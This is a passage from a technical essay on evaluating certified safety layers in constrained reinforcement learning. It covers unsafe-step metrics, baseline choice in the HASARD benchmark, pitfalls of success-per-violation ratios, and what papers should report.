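On the hardest circle task, CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that gives extra weight to the highest-cost outcomes, were both unsafe in 11% of training steps. But in the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC scored 0.50, which correspond to about 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. If anything, the metric favors WCSAC, because it uses the highest value in each batch. CPO collects ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collects one, and the highest of ten values tends to exceed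 a single value.

An agent can have a low score and still be unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.19 on the same task because it had settled on a short path straight through the forbidden area. Its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode, against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's final policy had almost no cost. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metric together with the cost curve.

Dividing cost by episode length matters when a fall ends the episode. A robot that falls after 20 steps, 17 of them unsafe, has a cost of 17 and meets a budget of 25, although it was unsafe 85% of the time. Eckel and colleagues observed this with a hopping robot. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than a variant of SAC, but its episodes were much shorter, and it scored worse on the new metric (0.85 compared with 0.76).

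The metric is zero for any certified layer that allows no violations, so it can't distinguish between such layers. It is more useful for describing the baselines and layers whose certificates permit some risk.

### The learner under the safety method

Most safe-learning methods modify an existing algorithm, and that algorithm affects the return too. For *HASARD*, the benchmark built on Doom, Tomilin and colleagues tested two ways of adjusting the penalty weight, gradient ascent and the PID update, with both PPO and TRPO. On the easiest level of Volcanic Venture, unconstrained PPO had a return of 51.6 and unconstrained TRPO had 41.0. The four constrained agents had nearly equal costs, between 49.9 and 52.0, but the apparent loss depends on the baseline:

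| Constrained agent | Return | Compared with PPO | Compared with TRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, gradient ascent | 42.4 | −18% | +3% |
| PPO, PID | 45.2 | −12% | +10% |
| TRPO, gradient ascent | 30.5 | −41% | −26% |
| TRPO, PID | 23.8 | −54% | −42% |

Comparing each agent with the unconstrained version of its own algorithm removes the strangest results, such as the 10% gain, but it doesn't yield a single figure for each safety method. With PPO, the PID update loses less return than gradient ascent, but with TRPO it loses more, so a loss measured with one learner may not apply to another. The ranking of the unconstrained learners can also change, since TRPO had the higher average return in Safety Gym.

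Differences in cost can also distort the comparison. On Precipice Plunge, TRPO with gradient ascent had a higher return than the PPO version (178 against 147) but also a much higher cost (309 against 45), although Tomilin and colleagues say that the TRPO versions meet the cost limit. The higher return is therefore not evidence of a better safety method.

The choice of controls also has a large effect. Agents in *HASARD* normally choose from 6 to 54 actions, depending on the task. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with the full game controls, which have 864 button combinations and two continuous inputs. With these controls, return fell by 31% on Remedy Rush and by 72% on Precipice Plunge. Extra controls shouldn't lower the best attainable return, so the larger action space must have made the tasks harder to learn. A shield also changes the available actions, so it can affect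 learning in the same way.

### Successes per violation

Some papers combine performance and safety in a single number. *Recovery RL* (2020) tests a method that switches to a learned recovery policy when a violation is likely. Its main result is that the method trades off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times in physical experiments.

A simple combined score divides the number of successes by the number of violations. If the score rises twentyfold, the agent may have had twenty times as many successes with the same number of violations, or a twentieth of the violations with the same number of successes. An engineer would want to know which happened, but the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

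The score breaks down near zero violations, where certified layers operate. Adding a small constant to the number of violations avoids dividing by zero, but the constant can then decide the ranking. Suppose four agents each attempt a task 1,000 times:

| Agent | Successes | Violations | Plain ratio | Adding 1 | Adding 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 900 | 100 | 9 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
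| Timid | 90 | 10 | 9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Careful | 900 | 1 | 900 | 450 | 818 |
| Certified | 400 | 0 | undefined | 400 | 4,000 |

The plain ratio is the same for the bold and timid agents, although one succeeds ten times as often as the other. A second violation, which could easily happen by chance, would halve the careful agent's ratio.

The careful agent beats the certified one with a constant of 1, but with 0.1 the certified agent scores almost five times as high. The ranking also depends on the length of the experiment. After 2,000 attempts at the same rates, the careful agent would have 1,800 successes and 2 violations, for a score of 600 with a constant of 1. The certified agent would have 800 successes and a score of 800, putting it ahead even though neither agent had changed.

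### What the layer already knows

A certified layer usually uses information that its baselines lack, and extra information can raise return even without a safety layer. In *HASARD*, adding depth measurements to the camera image raised unconstrained PPO's return by 34% on the second level of Precipice Plunge. On the second level of Armament Burden, marking each kind of object with its own colour raised a constrained agent's return by 21% at a similar safety cost. A layer that is given the distance to every obstacle may likewise improve an agent's results because of the extra information.

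One method can start with more knowledge than its rivals without this being obvious. Li and colleagues gave every method that learns the constraint 20,000 comparisons, but PbCRL used 18,000 of its comparisons before it started training its policy. Those 18,000 came from recordings of an agent that had trained with the true cost, whereas the rival methods collected their comparisons as they learned. *Recovery RL* also has a head start of this kind, because it uses recorded data to learn where violations occur before it learns the task.

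Wachi and colleagues avoided one such mismatch by excluding safe-exploration algorithms that need known, deterministic dynamics or an emergency reset policy, because their setting provides neither. This makes the comparison more even, but it doesn't show how much return the missing knowledge would have added.

Defenders of certified layers can reply that using prior knowledge is the whole point. A manufacturer knows roughly how hard its robot can brake, and has no reason to let an agent find out by crashing. For someone deciding whether to install the layer, this is a good answer. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to show that the layer's design, and not the model inside it, produced the result. The right baseline depends on the claim:

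| Claim | Fair comparison |
| --- | --- |
| The layer makes this robot safe with little loss of return | The same trained agent with and without the layer, which keeps its prior knowledge |
| The layer's design improves the result, not just its model | A baseline that can plan with the same model or use the same backup policy |
| One layer is less conservative than another | Both layers around the same agent, with the same model and safety requirement |
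| Agents learn better behind the layer | The same learner trained with and without the layer, then tested behind it both times |
| The safety requirement itself takes away little return | The best known safe policy against a well-tuned unconstrained one |

Claims about learning also require equal experience on both sides of the comparison, counting any used to build the layer, such as the experience used to train Oh and colleagues' fallback policy.

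### What a paper should report

Results for certified layers would be much easier to compare if each paper reported:

- return without any penalty for violations, with task success and violations listed separately, all in their original units
- the average cost, the share of episodes with a violation, the longest unbroken violation and the episode length, for every training run
- baselines at several cost limits, including one as close to zero as they can manage
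- the unconstrained version of the same learner, with equal tuning
- the same trained agent with and without the layer, and another agent trained behind it
- everything the layer received in advance, and the training steps and violations needed to produce it
- computing time, which can differ greatly between methods that count as equally safe (on a walking task, Keswani and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds per 1,000 steps for FOCAL and about 18 for FISOR)
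- at least one task small enough to calculate the best safe return exactly
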